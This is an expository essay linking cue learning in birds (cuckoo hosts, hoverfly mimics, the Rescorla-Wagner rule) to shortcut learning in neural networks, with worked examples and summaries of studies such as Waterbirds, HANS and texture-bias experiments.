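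The robins' rule protects them from the parasite they are likely to meet, the brown-headed cowbird, because its eggs are browner than theirs. The rule would be nearly useless against a parasite with bright blue eggs. Researchers could not have discovered this by testing the robins only with cowbird eggs, because "reject what is too brown" and "reject what is too different" both lead to rejecting those eggs.

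### Recognition by template or by comparison

A host can compare each egg with a template of its own eggs, as the signal detection account of egg rejection assumed. Or it can compare the eggs in the nest with one another and reject the odd one out, which biologists call discordancy. This method needs no memory of earlier eggs, but it can't work on a single egg. It also goes wrong if most of the eggs are parasites', because the host's own egg is then the odd one out.

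Yan, Wang and Liang tried to distinguish the two in the Oriental reed warbler, a relative of the reed warbler. In northern China, between 34% and 66% of its nests contain a cuckoo's egg. They tested some pairs before laying began, some when they had laid one egg, and some when they had laid several. Each nest received a plain white budgerigar egg, a budgerigar egg with painted black spots, or a real egg from another Oriental reed warbler. This table gives the share of eggs that the hosts rejected, including by abandoning the nest.

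| Stage of the nest | Plain budgerigar egg | Spotted budgerigar egg | Another warbler's egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before laying | 100% (12 of 12) | 83.3% (10 of 12) | 0% (0 of 10) |
| One host egg | 100% (10 of 10) | 70% (7 of 10) | 0% (0 of 10) |
| Several host eggs | 86.7% (13 of 15) | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 0% (0 of 10) |

The first row is the most informative because those birds had no eggs of their own in the nest, so comparison can't explain what they did. They kept all ten warbler eggs, so they weren't removing everything that appeared before they laid. If the birds relied mainly on comparison, they should also have rejected foreign eggs most often when the nest held several eggs. The rejection rates fell slightly instead, although with so few nests this could be chance.

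A template is the most likely explanation, but it seems to be a template for the eggs of the species, since the warblers accepted all 30 eggs from other females. (With 30 nests, a true rejection rate as high as 10% could still produce this result about one time in 24.) Yan and colleagues point out that the birds might instead have noticed a slight difference but set their acceptance threshold to keep such eggs, because throwing out one of their own would do more harm. The experiment also doesn't show whether the template is inborn or learned. To find out, researchers would have to compare first-time breeders with experienced birds.

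The spots on the budgerigar eggs made the warblers less likely to reject them, but an earlier and larger experiment on the same species found the opposite. Li and colleagues put clay eggs in 404 nests. Some were plain blue, and others had brown spots on a pale blue-green ground. The spotted eggs look much more like a warbler's egg to a human, but the warblers rejected them more often. The plain eggs may have been a better match in ultraviolet light, which birds can see and people can't, or the spots may have been a poor copy that gave the warblers something to notice. The two experiments used different materials and colours, so they don't necessarily conflict. However, whether a mimic is called good or poor in this literature often depends on how it looks to people.

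### Seeing the cuckoo

Sterelny's warblers consider whether a cuckoo has been nearby, as well as the egg itself. The biologist Rose Thorogood described the evidence in a University of Cambridge article on reed warblers. The birds can see a cuckoo at their own nest or learn of one from their neighbours' alarms, and they ejected an odd egg only when both sources gave them reason for suspicion.

Great reed warblers may be different. *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue* reports a study that used continuous video of their nests to test whether birds that saw a cuckoo parasitise their nest were more likely to reject its egg. They were not, and rejection depended instead on the egg's appearance. Earlier experiments had found that hosts which saw a parasite at the nest were more likely to reject a poorly matching egg. So Sterelny's example has decent support in one species, but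 it may not extend even to a close relative.

Great reed warblers attack the adult cuckoo, and they recognise it largely by one cue, its yellow eye. Trnka, Prokop and Grim (2012), in *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, placed two stuffed birds half a metre from each nest and counted the attacks on each for one minute. In the first experiment, with 17 pairs, every pair attacked the cuckoo and 71% left a dove alone. The researchers then joined the front of one bird to the back of the other, and blackened the yellow eyes of another cuckoo. The eye accounted for most of the difference in attacks, while the barred underparts, which earlier researchers had thought important, had only a small effect.

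Sparrowhawks also have yellow eyes, so relying on this cue might be dangerous elsewhere. But Trnka and colleagues never saw a sparrowhawk at their site in the breeding season, and a record of over 85,000 prey items from central European sparrowhawks contained no warblers of this group. In Sterelny's terms, the environment was transparent enough for one cue to work. The warblers also usually approach from above, where the cuckoo's eye is easy to see but its body hides its underparts.

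The cuckoo's barred underparts make it resemble a sparrowhawk, and one explanation for the resemblance is that it deters small birds from attacking. It doesn't always work, as *Reed warblers discriminate cuckoos from sparrowhawks* found that reed warblers mobbed stuffed cuckoos more than stuffed sparrowhawks. Krausová, Veselý and colleagues (2022), in *Red‐backed shrike (Lanius collurio) versus common cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, describe shrikes that attack cuckoos vigorously. These shrikes used to be among the cuckoo's most common hosts, but cuckoo chicks have become scarcer in their nests in central Europe over the last 30 years, perhaps partly because of this aggression.

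After laying, a female cuckoo often gives a loud chuckling call that resembles a hawk's. Reed warblers become as alert at this call as they do at a real hawk's, and they pay less attention to their eggs. *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior* describes the call as a way of getting the hosts off the nest. The cuckoo doesn't need to get past the warbler's egg check if it can trigger a response to something more urgent. Waiting for a second cue before reacting to a hawk could get a warbler killed, so one cue is likely to be enough to trigger this response.

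### Why do careful hosts feed the wrong chick?

A reed warbler may throw out an egg because of its markings and then feed a chick that looks nothing like its own. One explanation, evolutionary lag, is that chick recognition hasn't had time to evolve. Another, equilibrium, is that any better defence would harm the hosts more than it helped them. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, a conference lecture by Davies, concludes that lag probably explains why some hosts accept parasites and equilibrium explains why others do.

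In 1993, Arnon Lotem proposed an equilibrium explanation based on how hosts learn. If a host learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch, and a cuckoo has added an egg, the host's own eggs are still there, so at worst it will probably learn to accept both kinds. But if the host learns what its chicks look like from its first brood, and a cuckoo chick has already thrown out the others, it can learn only from the cuckoo and may reject all its own young from then on.

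A simplified version of the argument shows how serious this is. Let q be the share of nests in which a cuckoo chick ends up alone, and n the number of times a host breeds in its life. Let s be what it gains by rejecting a cuckoo chick, for instance by having time to nest again, as a fraction of a full brood. A host that accepts every chick raises n(1 − q) broods of its own on average. A host that learns from its first brood gets

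(1 − q) · [ 1 + (n − 1) · (1 − q + q · s) ]

The factor (1 − q) at the front is the chance that the host's first nest contains its own chicks. If it does, the host raises that brood and also gains from rejecting cuckoos from then on. If not, it raises nothing. The learner's total is the higher of the two only if s is greater than 1.

That condition is hard to meet, because rejecting one cuckoo chick would have to be worth more than a whole brood. With a cuckoo in 20% of nests, three breeding attempts and s at one half, a host that accepts every chick raises 2.4 broods on average, while one that learns raises 2.24. More cuckoos would not make this kind of learning worthwhile, because the condition doesn't contain q. They increase the gain from having learned correctly, but also the chance of learning the wrong chick.

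A good egg defence also reduces the need for a chick defence. If cuckoos lay in 20% of nests and the hosts throw out 80% of the cuckoo eggs, only 4% of nests will have a cuckoo chick. Recognising chicks is then useful only a fifth as often as it would be without egg rejection, while a mistake could still mean losing a healthy brood. Trnka and colleagues call this the rarer enemy hypothesis. It implies that a strong defence at one stage can keep a host species from evolving one at the next.

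Some hosts do reject chicks. Naomi Langmore, Sarah Hunt and Rebecca Kilner reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia deserted about 40% of nests with a lone chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which regularly parasitises them. The wrens deserted every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, a less frequent parasite, and never deserted their own broods. The researchers suggested that the begging calls of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo had evolved to resemble those of the fairy-wren, according to *Cuckoo calls?* (Taylor, 2003), a post to a birdwatching list.

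Two species of gerygone, another group of small Australian birds, go further and throw little bronze-cuckoo chicks out of the nest as soon as they hatch. Audubon's *the brilliant ways parasitic birds terrorize their victims* quotes Spottiswoode as saying it remains a mystery why more hosts don't do this.

These cases limit what Lotem's argument can explain. Bronze-cuckoo chicks also get rid of their nestmates, so a host that learned from its first brood would face the same danger as a reed warbler. But the argument only counts against that kind of learning. If a host had an inborn sense of how its chicks should sound, its first brood would not mislead it. A host could also become suspicious of any lone chick without knowing what its own chicks look like.

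Where hosts check chicks, parasites have had to become better mimics. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos make calls similar to those of fairy-wren chicks. When researchers moved some of the cuckoos to the nests of a different host, the buff-rumped thornbill, the cuckoos gradually changed their calls to match thornbill chicks. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports that shining bronze-cuckoo chicks in New Caledonia copy several visual features of their host's chicks, including white down. The common cuckoo chick has no such disguise, perhaps because reed warblers seldom reject chicks without one. The evidence for such comparisons is still limited, and *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026) calls the chick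 stage a major gap in research on parasites and hosts.

### Robust at which task?

How robust a reed warbler is therefore depends on the task, and an overall measure makes little sense. The bird can be hard to fool about an egg in June and easy to fool about a chick two weeks later, although its eyesight and brain have hardly changed. The two tasks give it different information, and mistakes have different consequences. A researcher who tested only its response to eggs would overestimate how well it recognises its young, and testing only its response to chicks would lead to the opposite error.

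Even within one task, the number of cues an animal uses isn't enough to tell how hard it is to fool. Reed warblers use two cues when they feed a brood, and the cuckoo still deceives them by exaggerating one. American robins reject most brown eggs but would accept almost any blue one. How hard an animal is to fool also depends on which cues it uses, how it combines them and what the mimics around it can copy.

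The hosts also show some response breadth. Seeing a cuckoo can lead a reed warbler to mob it, to call in a way that attracts its mate and neighbours, and to reject eggs more readily. *Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds* (2025) found that 21 species, from many families, give similar whining calls at their respective brood parasites. The earlier description of the warbler as using many cues for one decision was therefore incomplete, because the warbler also uses the sight of a cuckoo for more than deciding whether to keep an egg.

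Li and colleagues found something similar with eggs when they filmed 76 Oriental reed warbler nests. The warblers pecked at the clay egg in 85% of the nests but eventually rejected only 70% of the eggs, so some birds evidently recognised an egg as foreign but couldn't remove it. They abandoned the nest more often when the egg was large, and so harder to puncture or lift. A bird that recognises a foreign egg can therefore respond in at least two ways, depending on what it is able to do.

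But this flexibility has limits. A person who had tried and failed to get rid of a suspicious egg would also be suspicious of whatever hatched from it. A warbler could in principle do the same by remembering the strange egg, even if it had no idea what a cuckoo chick looks like. There is little sign that reed warblers do this. If they don't, they have several good cues that an egg is suspicious but stop using that information once the egg hatches, although it would still help them with the chick.

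## Why do birds and neural networks learn the most noticeable cue?

Many hoverflies are harmless but have black and yellow markings like a wasp's, which protect them from birds that avoid wasps. Some are very good copies, but others, which biologists call imperfect mimics, are easy for a person to tell from wasps. The survival of imperfect mimics is a puzzle because a bird should mistake a better copy for a wasp more often, so selection should have kept improving all the mimics.

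*Mimicry in motion and morphology* lists several possible explanations for imperfect mimicry. The mimics may look inaccurate only to people, or may still be evolving. Something may limit how accurate they can become, or greater accuracy may interfere with something else the insect needs. Selection for accuracy may be weak, or the mimics may benefit from quirks in how predators perceive and learn.

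In *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry*, Baharan Kazemi and colleagues (2014) trained blue tits to tell rewarding artificial prey from unrewarding prey that differed from it in colour, pattern and shape. They then gave the birds mimics that matched the unrewarding prey in only some of these features. The birds avoided mimics with the unrewarding prey's colour about as much as they avoided perfect copies. Mimics that shared only its pattern or only its shape got hardly any protection.

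The birds could see all three features. When colour, pattern or shape was the only difference between the prey, the birds learned to use it, though they learned colour fastest. Kazemi said in a press release, *Poor mimics can succeed as long as they mimic the right trait* (2014), that the birds learned each feature easily on its own. Pattern and shape lost their effect only when colour was also present. Psychologists call this overshadowing, which means that a more noticeable cue prevents an animal from learning an equally informative one.

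Birds may have good reason to put colour first. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* suggests that pattern and shape are less reliable guides because they vary with distance and viewing angle. But if birds judge prey by colour, a fly with the right colour gains little from also evolving a narrow waist.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for learning that can produce overshadowing. On their account, an animal predicts what will happen by adding up the strengths of all the cues it senses. It then compares the prediction with the outcome and adjusts every cue that was present:

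ΔVᵢ = αᵢ · β · (λ − ΣVⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the strength of one cue, and ΔVᵢ is how much that strength changes after one trial. αᵢ is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, and β is how strongly the outcome drives learning. λ is the strength that would predict the outcome perfectly. The bracket is the remaining error, which all the cues share.

Suppose a bird meets a nasty insect with two cues, A and B, which always occur together. A has a salience of 0.4, B has a salience of 0.1, and β and λ are both 1.

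| Trial | Error before the trial | Strength of A afterwards | Strength of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The error halves on each trial, and A always gets four times as much of the correction as B. Once the two cues together predict the outcome, no error is left to learn from, so B stays at 0.2 however many more insects the bird meets. If each cue were learned alone, B would pass 0.9 after 22 trials and A after five. This matches Kazemi and colleagues' finding that their birds could learn any of the features separately.

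A mimic of A alone now gets 80% of the response, and a mimic of B alone 20%. If the bird avoids any insect whose total is above 0.6, the first mimic is as safe as a perfect copy and the second has no protection.

If the two cues were equally salient, each would end at 0.5, and a mimic would need both to pass the same threshold. *Multi-trait mimicry and the relative salience of individual traits* (2015) reports an experiment that fits this prediction. The unrewarding prey had two colours, black and blue. In one treatment, blue tits found the colours about equally noticeable, and a mimic needed both to do well. In another, blue was more noticeable, and mimics with blue alone did well. This is better evidence for the explanation than the first experiment, because the researchers changed the relative salience of the cues and the birds' responses changed with it.

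The rule also helps explain the exaggerated cues in the previous section. If the bird's response is proportional to the amount of a cue, doubling A adds 0.8 to the total, while doubling B adds only 0.2. Similarly, Gamberale-Stille, Kazemi and colleagues (2018) found in *Biased generalization of salient traits drives the evolution of warning signals* that the prey difference that chickens learned fastest also biased their responses to new prey the most.

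But a cue's salience depends on the outcome it is paired with. *How cognitive biases select for imperfect mimicry* (2018) describes bumblebees that foraged on artificial flowers. The bees ignored the other cues when the researchers paired blue with sugar, but not when they paired it with unpleasant chemicals. Rats likewise associate a light or a tone with an electric shock, and a taste with nausea, but not the other way round. The rule can't reproduce this as it stands, because it multiplies every cue's salience by the same β. A change of outcome can make all learning faster or slower but can't change which cue gets the larger share. To fit the bees' behaviour, the rule would need a separate salience for each pairing of a cue with an outcome.

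Overshadowing in a test may also come from how an animal chooses rather than what it has learned. *I remember you! Multicomponent warning signals and predator memory* reports that great tits learned to tell apart prey that differed in colour and pattern. Four weeks later, birds that could use only colour did as well as birds that saw the original prey, but birds that could use only pattern did worse. All the prey in the pattern test were cyan, so these birds may have kept choosing by colour even though it no longer helped. They might have remembered something about the pattern without acting on it.

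### The same rule in a network

The simplest possible network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Write xⱼ for an input that is 1 if cue j is present and 0 if it isn't, and let the loss on one example be half the squared error:

ℓ = ½ · (λ − ΣVⱼxⱼ)²

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of this loss with respect to Vᵢ is −(λ − ΣVⱼxⱼ) · xᵢ, so a step downhill, with a learning rate of ηᵢ, is

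ΔVᵢ = ηᵢ · (λ − ΣVⱼxⱼ) · xᵢ

If ηᵢ = αᵢβ, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so the rule is gradient descent on squared error with a separate learning rate for each cue. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks.

Engineers often give all the weights the same learning rate, but some cues still have more influence than others. If a cue enters the network as the number a instead of 1, its weight changes a times as fast and each unit of weight adds a times as much to the answer, so its effective salience is a². In the example, cue A's input needs to be only twice as large as B's for the network to learn A four times as fast. A cue has the same advantage if it covers four times as many pixels, because each pixel has its own weight and all of these weights change at once.

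### When the less noticeable cue predicts better

Cues A and B were equally informative, since each was always present when the insect was nasty. Suppose instead that A is right 80% of the time and B 90%, and that their errors are independent. The learner still only adds up cues, with answers and cues coded as +1 and −1. If it learns in small steps, the cues' strengths settle on average at about 0.28 for A and 0.67 for B, whatever their saliences. When the cues disagree, the learner correctly follows B, the more reliable cue.

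With learning rates of 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B, the average strengths after 50 examples are 0.45 and 0.25, so the learner still relies more on A, the worse cue. B catches up only after about 120 examples. In this case, salience affects how long the learner relies on the worse cue, but not which cue it relies on in the end. It decided the final result in the earlier example only because any two strengths that added up to 1 would have predicted the insects perfectly.

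Deep networks, which have additional layers between input and answer, can keep relying on the worse cue even after training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) investigated this by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how well the feature predicts the right answer in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can pick it up from the input.

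Their artificial data had two classes and two features. A core feature gave the right answer 90% of the time, and a potential shortcut did so no more often than that. Within each class, each feature followed a bell curve, and the two were correlated. The researchers turned each pair of values into a list of 100 numbers and could make either feature more available by scaling up its part of the list. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 that evenly covered the possible combinations, including those where the features disagreed.

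Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because it carries information. If it is right 85% of the time, for example, the best possible classifier for these data gives it about 40% as much weight as the core feature. So Hermann and colleagues measured each network's "shortcut bias", which is how much more it relied on the shortcut than the best classifier did, on a scale from −1 to +1.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. One network in the paper had a bias of 0.53. The bias was greater in deeper networks and in those that apply a nonlinear activation function to the numbers passing between layers. The most common such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function,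 a network of any depth can only add up its inputs with different weights, like the learner in the example. These linear networks had much less bias.

The same thing happened with pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and let the colour of each shape indicate the class. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, relied more on the circle as it got bigger relative to the square. With a large enough difference in size, it relied more on the circle even when the square was more predictive. The researchers also used photographs of birds on land and water, the task from the first section. As the background became more predictive, the network relied on it more than its predictiveness justified. The network correctly classified more of the birds on misleading backgrounds when the researchers removed parts of the background, removed its colour or made the bird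 bigger.

### Can the better cue catch up?

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theory of the bias, for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They use a known approximation, the neural tangent kernel, which turns the training of such a network into a simpler problem that they can analyse. Write a for a feature's amplification and μ for the distance between the average of one class and the line halfway between the classes, so that a larger μ means a more predictive feature. They prove that linear networks have no availability bias by their measure, and that in a ReLU network the sign of

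a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

shows which feature has more influence. If the two are equally predictive, the more available one always has more.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this formula, the second has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the first. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would need about five times the first's amplification. The formula predicts only which feature has more influence, not how much more. The theory relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of Hermann and colleagues' measure of influence, so it may be very small near these thresholds.

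The result for linear networks is compatible with overshadowing, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule produced by simple addition. The theory measures bias by whether rescaling a feature changes the form of the network's answers, and a linear network in this setup has only one possible form. Its answers can still depend mainly on the more noticeable of two redundant cues.

A deep network may get stuck because it can memorise exceptions. The learner that only added up two cues could not eliminate its error while it relied on A, so it kept shifting towards B. A large network can use the shortcut for most of its examples and memorise the labels of the rest. This removes the training error that would otherwise push it towards the better feature.

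The usual loss for classification, called cross-entropy, has a similar effect before the error is gone. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues published a theoretical analysis of it in 2021. As Hermann and colleagues summarise it, a network that minimises cross-entropy may learn only some of the predictive features and miss others. With two classes, the push that an example gives to the weights is proportional to

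1 / (1 + eˢ)

where s is the network's score in favour of the right answer. At a score of 0, the push is 0.5. At a score of 4, it is 0.018, which is less than 4% as much. If a shortcut alone brings the score to 4, any other feature in that example learns at less than 4% of its original speed. It never stops completely, so in principle the network could learn the other feature, but engineers may stop training long before then. Pezeshki and colleagues described features by their "strength", which Hermann and colleagues criticise for mixing predictivity with availability.

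Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked how features changed during training. Their network had to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, and the digits were coloured red or green. The network learned the colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later, much as B overtook A in the two-cue example. Random noise in the images made the network rely more on colour, although the noise was unrelated to the answer.

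In their theory, each training example is a player in a game, with two strategies. An example can push the weights mainly in a part of the network that handles the core feature or in a part that handles the shortcut. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss, which depends on where the other examples are pushing. For instance, if the shortcut part has had more training so far, their formula can give these payoffs:

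| This example trains | Others train the core part | Others train the shortcut part |
|---|---|---|
| The core part | 1.05 | −0.53 |
| The shortcut part | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Each example gets its highest payoff when all the examples train the core part. But an example that trains the core part while the others train the shortcut gets a negative payoff, so its loss rises. If the others are split evenly, the average payoff is 0.26 for training the core part and 0.49 for training the shortcut. Training the core part has the higher payoff only when more than about 62% of the others do the same. It is stable for all the examples to train the core part or for all to train the shortcut, so a network that starts by learning the shortcut may stay with it even though learning the core part would reduce the loss more.

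Li and colleagues conclude that whether a network learns the shortcut or the core feature depends on how random its training is. A network that averages over all its examples before each step tends towards the shortcut, while one that uses small random batches tends towards the core feature. Their experiment with coloured digits supports this, since smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour. However, the theory assumes that there is exactly one core feature and one shortcut, and that a separate part of the network for each has already formed early in training. It is an open question whether the theory describes a large network trained on ordinary photographs.

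### Great tits and printed wasps

A bird that ignores pattern when colour is enough might still use much finer differences if it had a reason to. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, tested how fine those differences could be. They scanned real flies and wasps, computed intermediate forms between them and printed these in full colour. A "75% wasp" was three-quarters of the way from a fly to a common wasp in shape, colour, pattern and size. To a human eye, it looked much more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does.

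The birds were wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge. At each feeding station, they found small dishes with a printed insect on each lid. Dishes with a fly had a mealworm inside, and dishes with a wasp had nothing. On the first day the birds showed no preference. After three weeks, 88% of the first 15 dishes they opened at each station had a fly on the lid.

The researchers then added the intermediate insects, all with mealworms. The birds opened the dishes with the least wasp-like insects first and those with wasps last. After about ten more days, they could tell every mimic from the wasps, including the 75% mimics, although they still opened those later than the less accurate ones. In a separate test, the birds could tell at least some printed insects from real ones but still applied what they had learned to dead flies and wasps.

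These results don't contradict Kazemi and colleagues, because the mimics in this experiment differed from the wasps in all four features at once. A great tit could have found the mealworms by learning to see finer differences in colour while ignoring pattern and shape. The experiment shows how well the birds could discriminate, but not how many cues they used.

Taylor and colleagues trained 30 domestic chicks to expect food with a printed fly and none with a printed wasp, then showed them mimics with different combinations of features to separate the effects of each. The chicks attacked everything, but they hesitated longer over a wasp (a median of 1.28 seconds) than over a fly (0.86 seconds). Their hesitation over a mimic depended most clearly on its colour. Size seemed to matter too, although the fly was only 2 mm longer than the wasp, while pattern and shape had weaker effects. These results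 fit overshadowing, because any one of the four features would have been enough to find the food in training.

The chicks and the great tits may have differed because they stood to gain different things. The chicks had no reason to look beyond the most noticeable cues. The great tits missed a mealworm when they treated a 75% mimic as a wasp, so they had an error to learn from. Opening a wasp's dish by mistake wasted only a little time. A real wasp might sting, so a bird that can tell a hoverfly from a wasp may still do best to avoid both, as the earlier threshold calculations showed. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry?* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) had already suggested that mimics might be fully protected even from predators that can tell them apart from the species they copy.

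Another of Taylor and colleagues' experiments supports the idea that incentive matters, but less directly. They gave wild tits a larger set of insects that were mostly wasp-like, and at some stations they added a second species of wasp. The birds began with a strong preference for the fly but became less selective over about ten days, whether there were one or two species of wasp. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the birds were less motivated to tell the insects apart because it had become so hard. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure difficulty and motivation separately. In the bumblebee study, by contrast, changing the penalty for errors didn't affect how often the bees visited imperfect mimics.

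Some invertebrate predators were much easier to fool than great tits. Praying mantises and crab spiders treated an insect that was half fly and half wasp about the same as a full wasp, while jumping spiders did so only when the insect was 75% wasp. Mantises' poorer colour vision may partly explain why they differed from jumping spiders. But the researchers tested only eight mantises and nine jumping spiders. They also trained all these invertebrates with an unpleasant experience instead of an empty dish, so the comparison with great tits mixes differences in ability with differences in training and incentive.

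Only the predators' response matters to the mimics, whatever its cause. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* points out that if selection for accuracy is weak, predators should respond alike to the mimic and the species it copies, even though the two look different. Mantises and crab spiders did so with the half-wasp, but great tits did not. A hoverfly species that lives mainly among mantises could remain a poor copy indefinitely, while one that lives among hungry, experienced great tits should keep evolving a closer resemblance.

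The great tits became much harder to fool during the experiment without gaining any new behaviour. They could either open a dish or leave it throughout. They got better at recognising wasps because the researchers kept giving them mimics that their first rule got wrong.

A network that has already fitted its training set with a shortcut has no such errors to learn from, so more examples of the same kind would change it little. It would need examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and enough of them that it couldn't memorise the exceptions.

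## Which shortcuts do neural networks take, and can training remove them?

Researchers often study shortcuts with the Waterbirds data, in which one training picture in twenty is an exception of this kind. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the data for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest, and gave the rest the opposite background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

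Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, until it classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds, it was right 97.3% of the time. But when they sorted the test pictures into four groups by type of bird and background, its accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%. Errors in a small group barely change the average. Waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the pictures, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

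The network got all 56 of the waterbirds on land right in training, so it probably memorised many of them instead of learning to recognise a waterbird anywhere.

### Breaking the correlation

An out-of-distribution test reveals more of a shortcut the more thoroughly it breaks the correlation between the feature and the right answer. Suppose a rule uses only the background and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water. If the background matches the bird in a share m of the pictures, the rule's accuracy is m. By comparison, a hypothetical network that gets 98% of birds right on a matching background and 60% on a misleading one has an accuracy of 0.98m + 0.60(1 − m).

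| Test pictures | Background rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 95%, as in training | 95% | 96% |
| Background is random (matches in 50%) | 50% | 79% |
| Background is reversed (matches in 5%) | 5% | 62% |

The network and the rule differ by only one percentage point on the ordinary test, although the network has learned a good deal about birds and the rule uses no information about them. The difference grows to 29 points when the backgrounds are random and 57 when they are reversed.

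Worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy in any group, is stricter than any of these averages. The background rule gets every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% however rare those pictures are. The measure can be unreliable when the worst group contains only a few pictures, so Sagawa and colleagues put equal numbers of each type of bird on land and water in their test set. They could do this because they had made the pictures themselves, whereas researchers using ordinary photographs have to find enough exceptions.

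### Faces, sentences and X-rays

The same network had a similar problem when it was trained to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. The network was right 94.8% of the time on average, but only 41.1% of the time in the group where it did worst.

Neural networks also take shortcuts with language. In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. People paid to write contradictions for MultiNLI, a large collection of these sentence pairs, often used words such as "never" and "nobody". Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a leading language network at the time, on MultiNLI. Its accuracy was 82.5% on average, but 65.7% in the worst of six groups, defined by the right answer and whether the second sentence contained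 such a word.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a different shortcut, in which a network judges that one sentence entails another because the two share words. They wrote a test, called HANS, with many pairs for which this gives the wrong answer. It targets three versions of the shortcut, which these invented pairs illustrate:

| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
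|---|---|---|
| All the words of the second appear in the first | The judge who the lawyer thanked smiled. | The judge thanked the lawyer. |
| The second is an unbroken run of words from the first | The nurse near the singer laughed. | The singer laughed. |
| The second is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the guard slept, the prisoner escaped. | The guard slept. |

BERT and the other networks that McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI did very poorly on HANS. Ordinary sentence pairs would not have revealed this weakness, because sentences that share all their words usually have related meanings.

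In medicine, the shortcut may be a feature that a doctor would never think of using. The pneumonia network from the first section, which could recognise the hospital, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions.

An invented example shows how much a network can gain from the hospital alone. Suppose that two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and that 30% of the scans at hospital A show pneumonia but only 2% at hospital B. A rule gives every scan from A a high score and every scan from B a low one. If a researcher picks one scan with pneumonia and one without, the chance that the first comes from A is 0.94, and the chance that the second does is 0.42. Counting ties as half right, the rule ranks the pair correctly with a probability of

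0.94 × 0.58 + ½ × (0.94 × 0.42 + 0.06 × 0.58) = 0.76

Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the probability falls to 0.5, which is chance level. A researcher can therefore expose this shortcut by scoring each hospital separately, without collecting new scans.

### Do image networks rely on texture?

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, one of the networks, chose it 22.1% of the time, and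 the other three did so between 17% and 43% of the time.

Texture is a less clear case of a shortcut than a background, since an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. Texture is also enough to classify much of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches 9 pixels square, far too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

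Later researchers have questioned whether the experiment measured what it seemed to. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture filled the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared only once. The human participants answered by clicking icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

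Burgert and colleagues removed features instead of setting them against each other. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also broke up the shapes of the object's parts. They reduced texture by smoothing the picture with a filter that preserves edges. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy with less texture and 83% with the 3 × 3 shuffle. With the 6 × 6 shuffle, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear.

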